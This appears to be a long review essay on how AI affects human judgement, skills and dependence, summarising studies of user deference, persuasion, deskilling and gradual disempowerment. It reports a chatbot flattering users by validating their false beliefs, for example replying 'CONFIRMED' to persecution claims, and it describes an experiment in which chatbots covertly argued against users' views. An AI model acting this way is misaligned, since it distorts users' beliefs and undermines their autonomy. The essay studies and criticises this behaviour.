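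These results do not prove that the participants were unreasonable. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational". Ordinary chatbots often answer such puzzles correctly, and nobody had warned the participants that this one was rigged. Although the chatbot was wrong half the time, people who had it scored about 51% in the first experiment if the two kinds of puzzle count equally, slightly better than working alone.

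The lack of checking is more worrying than the scores, because these answers were easy to check. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. People who skip a ten-second check are unlikely to do one that takes an afternoon. With a nearly faultless AI, this habit would cause few wrong answers, but it would leave people exposed to anyone who deliberately made the AI's answers wrong, as Shaw and Nave did.

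### When users hand over their judgement

Puzzles have right answers and low stakes. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when people talk to a chatbot about their own lives. The team, which included researchers at Anthropic, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from one week in December 2025.

This paper introduces the idea of situational disempowerment and illustrates its three forms with a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a local forest. The person's beliefs are inaccurate if an AI convinces them that the area is degraded scrubland when it is home to endangered species. Their value judgement is not authentic if the AI pressures them, without their noticing, into putting economic needs above a forest they care about. Their action does not fit their values if they understand the facts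 and value the forest, but lack the time to write a public comment and ask the AI to write it, and the comment misstates their position.

By this definition, deferring is not in itself disempowering. Daniel isn't disempowered if he follows accurate advice that fits his values. But transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Signs of it included a chatbot confirming a delusion and a user letting the chatbot decide who was morally right or make personal decisions for them. Other Claude models rated the transcripts, and in a validation test over 95% of their ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale.

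Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe risks to value judgements and to actions were rarer, though each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. At these rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs.

The risks were concentrated in personal matters. Moderate or severe risk appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. Some users asked what to write to a romantic interest, sent the chatbot's words almost unchanged, and came back for the next message. Others asked whether a partner was manipulative, and the chatbot called the partner "toxic"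 or "narcissistic" after hearing one side. In the worst cases, it answered claims of surveillance and persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". The chatbot more often agreed with what users already believed than made things up outright.

About 1 conversation in 2,100 showed signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and about 1 in 5,600 showed signs that a user had acted against their own values. Some people who had sent messages drafted by the chatbot regretted it at once, writing "It wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Most of those who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret and went on believing them. The researchers found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement, but they could detect one only if the user recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation. The true rates of harm are probably higher than those measured. However, the figures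 for potential harm include many people who delegated a decision and were happy with the result.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. The rise followed the release of two new Claude models in May, but it was gradual, which suggests that the models were not the only cause. Personal topics became more common, but the share also rose within those topics. Users may have grown more willing to confide in the chatbot, or different people may have started leaving ratings, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

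Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those in which they had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only when there were signs, often including regret, that users had acted or judged against their own values. An AI trained to earn immediate approval could therefore learn to encourage the wrong kind of deference, though developers could train it differently.

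A more capable AI could write messages that suit their senders better, which should reduce one source of regret. But it might still agree with users' false beliefs, because flattery comes from what training rewards.

### Advice from a better persuader

Deference is a free choice only if people can judge the adviser independently and change their minds. A persuasive enough adviser might produce their trust in it as well as their decisions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how persuasive today's systems are. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had helped choose the topics, had prepared for about eight hours, and could win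 up to £1,000.

AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. After the debaters practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, the AI still moved opinion 4.1 points further than they did. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and canvassers by about 7 pence.

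The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. The AI replied with 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed opinions more, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had lied.

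This weakens the common advice to ask an AI for its reasons instead of just its verdict. Reasons help people who can assess them. But the unrestricted AI made an average of about 37 claims in a quarter of an hour. Most people can assess only a few of that many, and the rest may persuade them anyway. Many would probably object if they learned that they had changed their minds this way, which by John Christman's test of autonomy makes it doubtful that the new opinion is their own. However, among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

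Secret persuasion in everyday use was far weaker. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, some participants' chatbots began to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point in a yes/no vote. A single open conversation on the subject moved other participants' opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

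The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added prompts to discuss the economy, 40% of the people in that group never saw it mentioned. Those who did receive the arguments also changed their views little, perhaps because a passing mention is much less persuasive than a sustained discussion. Users of the covert chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues had deliberately kept the arguments restrained, so a company that cared less about detection might persuade more effectively, at the risk of losing customers.

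The two studies are compatible. AI is persuasive when someone spends several minutes discussing a subject with it, and weakly persuasive when it has to work the subject into a conversation about something else. This is fairly reassuring about elections, since few people discuss them with chatbots, but less so about deference, because people who ask an AI what to do about an illness or a marriage start the long conversation themselves. The experiment also doesn't show that a superintelligence would need many opportunities to persuade someone, or that its attempts would be as easy to notice.

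Daniel would be in that position if he asked the AI which treatment to choose. He could not rely on its account of why he should trust it, however convincing. He would need evidence from a source that neither the AI nor its developer controlled, such as a rival company's AI or a hospital's records of how patients who followed its advice had fared.

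## How using AI affects people's own skills

People who hand a task to an AI get less practice at it, and they can end up doing it badly on their own for three different reasons. For example, three translators might each translate a page badly on their own after working with an AI for two years. Ana translated well before she had the AI but has become worse because she rarely works without it, which is called deskilling. Ben never learned to translate well because he let the AI write every first draft from the start of his training, which is called never-skilling. Carla can still translate as well as ever, but she has grown used to instant drafts, finds the work tedious and gives up halfway. Her effort might return after a week without the AI or if she were promised a bonus.

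A single bad test result is not enough to tell these cases apart. To show deskilling, researchers would test experienced people without AI, give an AI to a random half of them for some months, then take it away and test everyone again. They would need the half without AI for comparison because a heavier workload or a harder second test could also lower scores. To show never-skilling, they would randomly assign half of a group of beginners to learn with AI, then test everyone without it on new problems, preferably weeks later. To detect a drop in effort, they could pay for correct answers or repeat the test after a few days of unaided work. If the gap between the two groups closed quickly, the people who had used AI probably still had the ability.

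Good work done with an AI doesn't show what a person has learned. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) separates performance, which is what people produce with help, from learning, which is what they can do later without it. Struggling to remember a fact or find a mistake slows people down but often makes learning last longer, so psychologists call such struggles "desirable difficulties". An AI that removes them could therefore improve people's work while reducing how much they learn.

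### A quarter of an hour with a chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked on fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group a chatbot that already had the solutions, so participants could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After 12 problems the chatbot disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more alone. Those who had used it solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% in the control group. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

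Part of the 17-point gap probably came from which participants the researchers excluded. They left out anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 with the chatbot, because someone who couldn't do fractions could still pass by copying its answers. The researchers therefore compared nearly everyone in the AI group with the more able three-quarters of the control group.

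The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by testing everyone on three easy fractions before the chatbot appeared. The researchers then excluded similar shares of both groups, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. Chance would not easily produce that gap, but it could easily produce the difference in skipping, which was 10% against 7%. In the third experiment, 201 people answered questions about short texts. Those who had lost the chatbot got 76% right and skipped 8%, while the control group got 89% right and skipped 1%. The evidence for lower unaided scores is fairly consistent, but the evidence that people give up more easily is mixed.

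In the second experiment, the harm was concentrated among the 61% of chatbot users who said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. The 37 people who said they had not used the chatbot at all solved 89%, probably because they were more able or more determined from the start, even though the easy first test had shown no clear difference. A similar difference may explain some of the gap between people who wanted answers and people who wanted hints, so these results don't establish that asking for hints is harmless.

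These results do not show deskilling in the full sense, because adults do not forget fractions in 15 minutes. The control group had just worked through about a dozen problems, and the chatbot users may have missed that practice. They may also have tried less hard, since their pay did not depend on their answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that when an AI answers in seconds, people come to expect problems to take seconds, so working alone feels harder. They also think that people who never struggle alone don't find out what they are capable of. Nobody knows whether the effect lasted even a few hours, because the final problems came immediately after the chatbot was removed. But a better AI would not remove the effect, because this chatbot already had the right answers.

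### Learning something new with AI

Never-skilling is easier to study than deskilling, because beginners can learn something measurable in an hour. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the marks, though the paper gives the figure as 17%. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

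The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors in code. Programmers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. Screen recordings showed that four people left all the coding to the AI, and they averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts, and fixed their own errors, averaged 65% and took only about two and a half minutes longer. Two others had the AI write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and they also did well. These groups are tiny, and people chose how to work, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one between hints and answers.

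Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with AI agents that carry out whole tasks, because users would no longer have to think about what to ask. Such research may also become hard to do, since in their early trials between a quarter and a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway.

How developers set up the AI also seems to matter. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested two AI tutors on about 1,000 Turkish high-school students learning mathematics. According to Fan, a plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but on a later exam without AI, its users scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. The second tutor used the same model with instructions to give hints instead of solutions. It raised practice scores by 127%, and its users did not do detectably worse on the exam, so the hints seem to have prevented most of the harm. But Fan reports no exam gain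 to match the improvement in practice. A teacher who looked only at practice scores would have greatly overestimated how much students learned from either tutor.

In other experiments, AI helped people learn. In a study by Contractor and Reyes (2026), 211 people studied and then took a supervised test without AI. Those who had studied with an AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked the AI for explanations, while those who had used it to write text lost their advantage once they no longer had it. Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 968 people practise responding with empathy while an AI only commented on their attempts, and their skill improved by almost one standard deviation.

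The longest follow-up among these experiments is less encouraging. In Barcaui (2025), 120 Brazilian undergraduates took a surprise test 45 days after studying a topic. Those who studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who studied traditionally.

Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) found only 52 studies of AI in education, out of 1,686 papers, that could test cause and effect. In this review, Walker, Fesler and colleagues conclude that students are more likely to learn when AI helps them understand something than when it produces their work, although neither use helps consistently. In several studies, students enjoyed learning with AI more, or found it easier, but didn't learn more. People may therefore not notice when they aren't learning, just as daily chatbot users can feel more capable without being so.

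Outside experiments, students often choose the less promising use of AI, asking for finished answers. Fan cites an analysis of 574,740 student conversations with Anthropic's Claude, in which about 47% consisted of a request and an answer with little further engagement. Some of those students may have studied the answer afterwards. But Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) found signs of harm on a mathematics platform used by American schools and colleges. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on practice problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs, which were harder to enter. In supervised tests, where cheating was difficult, their results on the easily pasted problems also fell relative to the graph problems.

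The psychologists Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that people acquire a skill by attempting something, failing and revising, and that seeing the finished product is no substitute. Looking at finished paintings, for example, does not teach someone to paint. If they are right, never-skilling would remain a danger however good the AI became. The argument can't be extended to all help, since people in the study by Contractor and Reyes learned from explanations. A superintelligence could also be an excellent teacher, able to find the exact step a pupil has misunderstood and set the right next problem. But the pupil would still have to work through that problem, even though they could ask for a complete solution at any time.

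### What a brain scan can show

A widely discussed study by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded electrical brain activity from the scalps of 54 people as they wrote essays with a chatbot, with a search engine or with no help. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), different parts of the brain worked together less when people had more outside support. In the first session, 83% of the chatbot users could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written.

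A comment published in 2026 criticised the study's analysis and reporting, and Margondai and colleagues treat the study as "suggestive at most". Even if every measurement were sound, it would mainly show that people think less about an essay while a chatbot is writing it. Showing that their writing skills had weakened would require testing them on a later essay written without the chatbot.

### Do experienced doctors lose their skill?

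The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it only on some days. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of patients on the days without AI in the three months after.

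Lost skill is one explanation, but other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the clinics filled the gap with patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. The doctors may have seen patients with fewer adenomas or worked faster. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that this could significantly affect detection. The average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed.

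Another result points to causes other than deskilling. On days with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they found before they had any AI. Hurried doctors or different patients would lower detection whether the AI was on or off, whereas lost skill would lower it on days with the AI on only if the AI failed to make up for the loss. However, the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

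In a letter to the journal under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the results more hopefully. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the other parts. A doctor who trusts the AI to spot growths might take more care to expose every fold of the bowel. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not settle the question.

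A study in Norway then tested the hypothesis with a different design. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the patients in whom a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
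|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with at most 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group did significantly better or worse than before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that when researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The Polish doctors' drop in performance, if real, may therefore have been like Carla's loss of effort, which can disappear once people get used to working alone again.

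The Norwegian result does not rule out deskilling. The experienced doctors found no more growths with the AI than without it, and some doctors disliked its sound signals and false alarms. They may have largely ignored it, which would have given them little chance to lose their skill. The number of patients also left a margin of error wide enough to allow for a true fall from 28% to about 23% among experienced doctors, almost as large as the Polish one. Of the seven less experienced doctors, three did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and all had up to two years of additional experience by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

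Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors, but reports conflict on how it affected their skills. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which pilots kept most of their manual skill but became worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Budzyń and colleagues cite a study in which heavy automation weakened pilots' manual flying. Both findings concern professionals who already had the skill, and they support the practice sessions that van de Sande and colleagues recommend.

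### No evidence over several years

No one has yet done the studies needed to show how years of everyday AI use affect people's abilities. The experiments with chatbots lasted between 15 minutes and a semester, and most tested people within days. Walker and colleagues found no evidence on whether learning gains last. Pedersen and colleagues mention a three-year study in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after they began using AI, but note that the doctors' growing experience could have affected the result. That study also covered only one narrow visual task, while a chatbot can take over planning, writing and reasoning as well.

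Short-term results cannot show how years of AI use affect people's skills. A 6-point drop after 15 minutes might add up over years of daily use, or it might disappear whenever people had a reason to try. Fan notes that AI companies have records of millions of conversations but don't know what their users can do without AI, which experimenters have measured in about a thousand people at most. Fan proposes a study in which volunteers would share their conversation records and take regular tests without AI, while researchers randomly varied whether the volunteers' AI gave answers, hints or comments on their own attempts. The study would have to begin while people with little experience of AI are still available for comparison.

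### If the tool is always there

Even if AI weakens people's skills, it may not matter, because people will have the AI. Few adults can work out a square root by hand, and hardly anyone minds. Plato worried that writing would weaken memory, but the benefits of literacy far outweighed any such loss.

Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' calculation and problem-solving. This is reassuring, but it does not test whether people lose skills they stop practising. The pupils were presumably still learning arithmetic from a teacher, and a calculator cannot choose which sum to do. Satellite navigation is a better test, because there the skill does seem to fade. In another study they cite, habitual users had worse spatial memory, which also declined more over three years. The researchers did not assign people to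 use navigation, so other differences between users may explain part of this.

Broader evidence also goes against the fear that technology dulls the mind. A review of 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults found that those who used digital technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. Some of this link may exist because people whose memory is failing stop using their devices. Margondai and colleagues think generative AI might not follow this pattern, since earlier tools stored information and calculated but left people to compose their own thoughts. They present this as a hypothesis with only weak support so far.

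Liu and colleagues answer the comparison with calculators by arguing that people need simple skills to learn harder ones. A child who never masters fractions will not be able to learn algebra, even with a calculator that handles fractions perfectly. This is a good reason to teach fractions today, when people still need algebra. It is a much weaker reason in a world with superintelligence, because the AI would do the algebra and whatever the algebra was for.

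People can therefore let many skills go if the AI stays available on acceptable terms, though they can count on that less as it becomes harder to stop using it. They could probably give up route-finding, spelling and most tax calculations, much as they gave up working out square roots by hand. But it would become harder to shift their effort to other skills. A doctor who no longer has to spot growths can concentrate on handling the camera, but with a superintelligence, there would be few parts of intellectual work where a person's attention improved the result. The skills still worth keeping would mostly be those that an AI can't exercise for someone.

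### Skills that would still matter

The most practical reason for people to keep their own skills is to judge the AI's work. An AI's developer may gain from slanted advice, a risk that calculators don't pose. Shen and Tamkin chose their quiz questions partly because people need to read and debug code to supervise an AI that writes it, and the gap between participants who used AI and those who didn't was widest in debugging. But even the best programmers could not follow everything a superintelligence did, so keeping today's checking skills would not be enough.

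People could still judge whether they had got what they wanted. Suppose a council asks an AI to redesign its bus routes to cut the average journey time, and the AI does so by dropping the three most remote villages. The councillors could catch this without knowing how to plan bus routes, as long as they know that an average can improve while some people lose their service, and think to ask who those people are. This takes much less skill than doing the job, which is a reason for hope. But the programmers Shen and Tamkin studied seem to have learned to find errors by making some, so people may have to do some of the work themselves to become good judges of it.

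Knowing what one wants is also partly a skill. A woman who has to speak at her father's funeral might start a draft about his career, find it false, and only then realise that she wants to talk about the summer he taught her to swim. An AI could have written a more polished speech in seconds, and she might have approved it without finding that out. Richardson and colleagues treat deciding which problems are worth working on as part of the work, and argue that this judgement develops through practice. If so, people who always start from a finished proposal may become good at choosing between proposals but poor at noticing when none of them reflects what they care about. This is an argument, not an experimental finding. An AI that asked the woman about her father before writing anything might also have helped her reach that memory.

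Finally, people value some skills for their own sake. A woman learning Welsh to talk with her grandmother wants to speak it herself, and an amateur pianist wants to play even if a machine plays better, so the calculator argument does not apply to them. A superintelligence would not stop anyone from practising and could make practice more rewarding, as Go players who improved by studying with AI have found. But most people have to get through a dull first year before they enjoy the violin, and if instant answers do make people less persistent, fewer will get that far. Ana used to translate well, so she knows what she has lost and can decide whether to regain it, but Ben has never translated a page well on his own and can't know whether he would have loved it.

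## Dependence: when people and institutions can no longer do without AI

Ana, the invented translator whose skill has faded, could go back to working without AI, but she would lose income and need months of practice. A person's or institution's exit cost is what they would lose if they stopped using AI. Someone who uses an AI regularly but would lose little by stopping relies on it, as a novelist does when she has an AI check her spelling. Reliance becomes dependence when stopping is impossible or would mean losing a great deal. A hospital depends on its AI if nobody on the staff can still plan a week of operations without it.

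People and institutions depend on AI when they can no longer do without it, whereas addicts feel cravings and carry on even when they want to stop. A diabetic depends on insulin without being addicted to it, and a teenager can be addicted to a game he doesn't need. Some people who treat a chatbot as their closest friend may be both. A firm or a ministry can become dependent through a series of sensible decisions, without the cravings that might alert its staff to the problem.

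### How the cost of stopping grows

Suppose Ana translates 100 pages a month on her own and 120 with the AI, and each year of using it cuts what she could do alone by 10%.

| Years with the AI | Pages a month with it | Pages a month if she stopped | Loss from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| 1 | 120 | 90 | 30 |
| 2 | 120 | 81 | 39 |
| 3 | 120 | 73 | 47 |

After three years, Ana would lose 47 pages of output if she stopped using the AI, compared with 20 at the start, although the AI is no more useful than it was. An equally talented translator who never adopted it still produces 100 pages to Ana's 120, so she is only 20 ahead. She would lose the other 27 pages because her own skill has declined. People who can't imagine working without AI may therefore be overestimating how much it has helped them.

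The AI's provider can profit from the lost skill too. If it starts charging the equivalent of 30 pages a month, Ana keeps 90. A translator who had never used the AI would refuse to pay, because she can do 100 alone. Ana will probably pay, because she can now do only 73 without it. She is then worse off than if she had never started using the AI. How hard it is for her to quit depends on how fast she can relearn. If her skill returned steadily over a year, she would end that year about 43 pages behind where she would have been had she kept paying, and she would make up the loss within the next five months. But she would need savings to get through the first few months.

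*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) models this process in a whole population. In the model, adopting AI takes no effort, but going back means rebuilding lost skill, which gets harder the longer people have used AI. A temporary advantage, such as a period of low introductory prices, can therefore lock a population into using AI if it lasts long enough. The faster skills fade, the less time this takes. Whether the population can return depends less on its average skill than on the skill of people who never adopted AI or did so only recently. A profession might therefore protect itself from lock-in by keeping a minority of members who work without AI.

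People may also return to working without AI if original work becomes more valuable. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), original work gains value because AI-assisted work becomes more alike as more people use AI. But AI that produces more varied work weakens this effect and can make widespread adoption harder to reverse. A superintelligence could presumably vary its work as much as its customers wanted, so the effect might be weak.

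*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a model in which dependence becomes irreversible once AI passes a critical level of capability. This result relies on the assumption that people relearn in proportion to the skill they have left, so those with almost none hardly recover. The assumption is doubtful for individuals, since every beginner starts with almost no skill and many learn well from a good teacher. It is more plausible for a society that has no teachers left. According to the paper, current evidence supports its rates of skill loss but not its threshold. In the same model, doing a fifth of all tasks without AI preserves 92% more capability than doing none without it, which suggests that modest practice could make it easier to stop relying on AI.

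### Why firms may let their fallback skills go

How much most people practise their skills will depend partly on their employers, who decide how much work goes to the AI. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm whose AI does a task better than its workers but sometimes fails, leaving them to do it alone. The firm chooses how much of the work to route through a worker. Involving workers more lowers output now but preserves the skill the firm will need when the AI fails.

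Let π be the probability that the AI fails, γ (gamma) the rate at which unused skill fades, and φ (phi) the rate at which an involved worker learns. To keep a worker's skill constant, the firm must involve the worker in this share of the work:

γ / (γ + φπ)

In one of the paper's illustrations, where γ is 0.3 and φ is 0.5, the share is 57% if the AI fails 45% of the time, 92% if it fails 5%, and 98% if it fails 1%. Workers learn partly by taking over when the AI fails, and a reliable AI gives them few chances to learn this way. Keeping up their skill therefore becomes more expensive as the firm needs it less. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation".

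If workers cannot move to another employer, the firm in the model values their skill only as a backup. It maintains less skill as the AI becomes more reliable, and none if the AI almost never fails. An AI that does better work but fails just as often does not change how much skill the firm maintains, because that skill affects the result only when the AI is down.

The outcome is less clear if workers can move between two firms that pay the same wages. Workers can take new skills to the rival firm, which discourages both firms from investing in those skills. If workers care little about which job teaches them more, both firms maintain less skill than a firm whose workers can't leave. But if workers care a lot, a firm can attract them by offering more practice, and may then maintain more skill. In this setting, a more capable AI leads firms to offer more practice, since workers have more to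 learn from it, while a more reliable AI can increase or reduce the amount of practice offered. A firm may also later benefit from skills that its rival paid for. In one numerical example, this lets a firm that doesn't train its workers at all earn more per worker than a rival that trains them fully (7.73 against 7.47).

A superintelligence could remove both reasons for maintaining skill. The firm would hardly ever need a backup, and workers would want practice for their careers only if some employer still paid for unaided skill, which Singh and colleagues assume would be the case. Their model also leaves out failures that hit many firms at once. A hospital whose AI breaks down can borrow staff from the next town, but not if every hospital uses the same AI and has let the same skills lapse. No single hospital has enough reason to insure against that, so regulators may have to require practice.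 The American aviation regulator already recommends that pilots regularly fly by hand.

### Could human reasoning reach a tipping point?

Dependence might also weaken the general ability to think. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) explore this with equations for two human abilities: fluid reasoning, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallised knowledge, which is what a person has learned. In the model, reasoning helps people acquire knowledge, which in turn gives them more to reason with. Without AI, both abilities settle at steady levels.

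In the model, AI can strengthen or weaken these links. Its influence depends on how capable it is relative to people. As that relative capability grows, the influence is small at first, then rises steeply and levels off. In the researchers' calibration, their benchmark AI systems had about 8% of the full effect.

In one model of how AI affects people's knowledge and reasoning, a tipping point can arise when AI weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge, as might happen if people read conclusions instead of working them out. They would then know less, reason less well as a result, and so learn still less. Their decline would also make the AI more capable relative to them, which would increase its influence. If the AI's capability stays below a critical level, knowledge and reasoning both settle at lower levels than before. Beyond that level, knowledge has no stable level left and the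 decline continues. As the AI's capability approaches the critical level, people recover more slowly from temporary setbacks.

The tipping point appears only under strong assumptions. At full strength, the AI's effect would have to more than cancel the normal contribution of reasoning to knowledge. With other settings, people end up better at both than they would without AI. This happens, for instance, if AI makes reasoning fade faster but also helps people turn reasoning into knowledge, and the proportional benefit is more than about 1.9 times the proportional harm. Jolakoski and colleagues varied the AI's effects instead of estimating them, and they know of no study that has tracked people's thinking over years of AI use, so no data favour one setting over another. Their model shows how a gradual change could have an abrupt result, but it does not show that this is likely.

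### When dependence is harmful

Nearly everyone in a rich country depends on farms and power grids. Few city dwellers could feed themselves for a year, and hardly anyone thinks they should learn to. Depending on a system that is hard to give up is therefore not harmful in itself. Dependence is more worrying if the system might fail, if its supplier can exploit the people who need it, or if those people could never go back to living without it.

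In E. M. Forster's short story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies air, food and conversation. They have forgotten how the Machine works as a whole. When the part that repairs it breaks down, nobody can fix it, and the people who depend on it die. A superintelligence could probably maintain itself much better than Forster's Machine, but a war or a decision by its owners could still cut people off. They would be less prepared for this if the system had run perfectly for fifty years than if it had failed every winter, because people plan for common failures, as hospitals do by keeping generators for power cuts.

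In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell discusses Forster's story and warns of human enfeeblement. He argues that civilisation has lasted because each generation had to teach the next how to run it, and that capable machines would remove that need. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) likewise describes enfeeblement as growing dependence on AI for thinking that people used to do themselves. City dwellers depend on farmers to grow wheat, but they could learn how from the thousands of people in their society who know, whereas enfeeblement would leave no one to learn from.

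A supplier gains power over its customers as it becomes harder for them to leave, as in Ana's case. By Philip Pettit's account of freedom, the supplier dominates them even if it never uses that power. Competition can limit the problem. If three companies sold equally good AI, Ana could leave any of them without giving up AI, and none could charge her much more than the others. Competition helps a firm less if its AI has spent ten years learning its procedures, because changing supplier would then be almost as disruptive as giving up AI. Governments often cap what electricity companies may charge because their customers also can't easily leave.

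Even severe dependence can be acceptable if people could end it or change its terms. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the permanent disempowerment of surviving humans as the loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's direction, with no realistic way of ever regaining it. Dependence need not lead to this, because people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules. Whether they would keep that power over a superintelligence depends partly on whether they were still needed. City dwellers depend on farmers, but farmers also depend on cities for tractors, doctors and customers, so neither can simply dictate terms.

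### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could slowly lose their collective influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI seizing power. Its first premise is that societies serve human interests fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because institutions cannot run without human work and thought. This dependence on people is easy to overlook because no society has ever existed without it. If AI removes it, the paper argues, people's deliberate steering will weaken too.

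People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas find it worthwhile to supply it, and because customers have money, mostly from their own work. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of American national income at around 60% for more than a century. If AI did the work, most people would lose their wages and, with them, their influence over what firms produce. A company that insisted on human decisions would lose business to faster rivals. Workers who expected automation might stop training for a profession years before AI could do it, which would hasten the change. In the milder outcome, people grow richer while their share of economic power shrinks. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they cannot afford necessities. Both outcomes assume that AI replaces nearly all human work, which today's systems cannot do. A superintelligence would come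 close in intellectual work, but it would need capable robots to replace plumbers and nurses.

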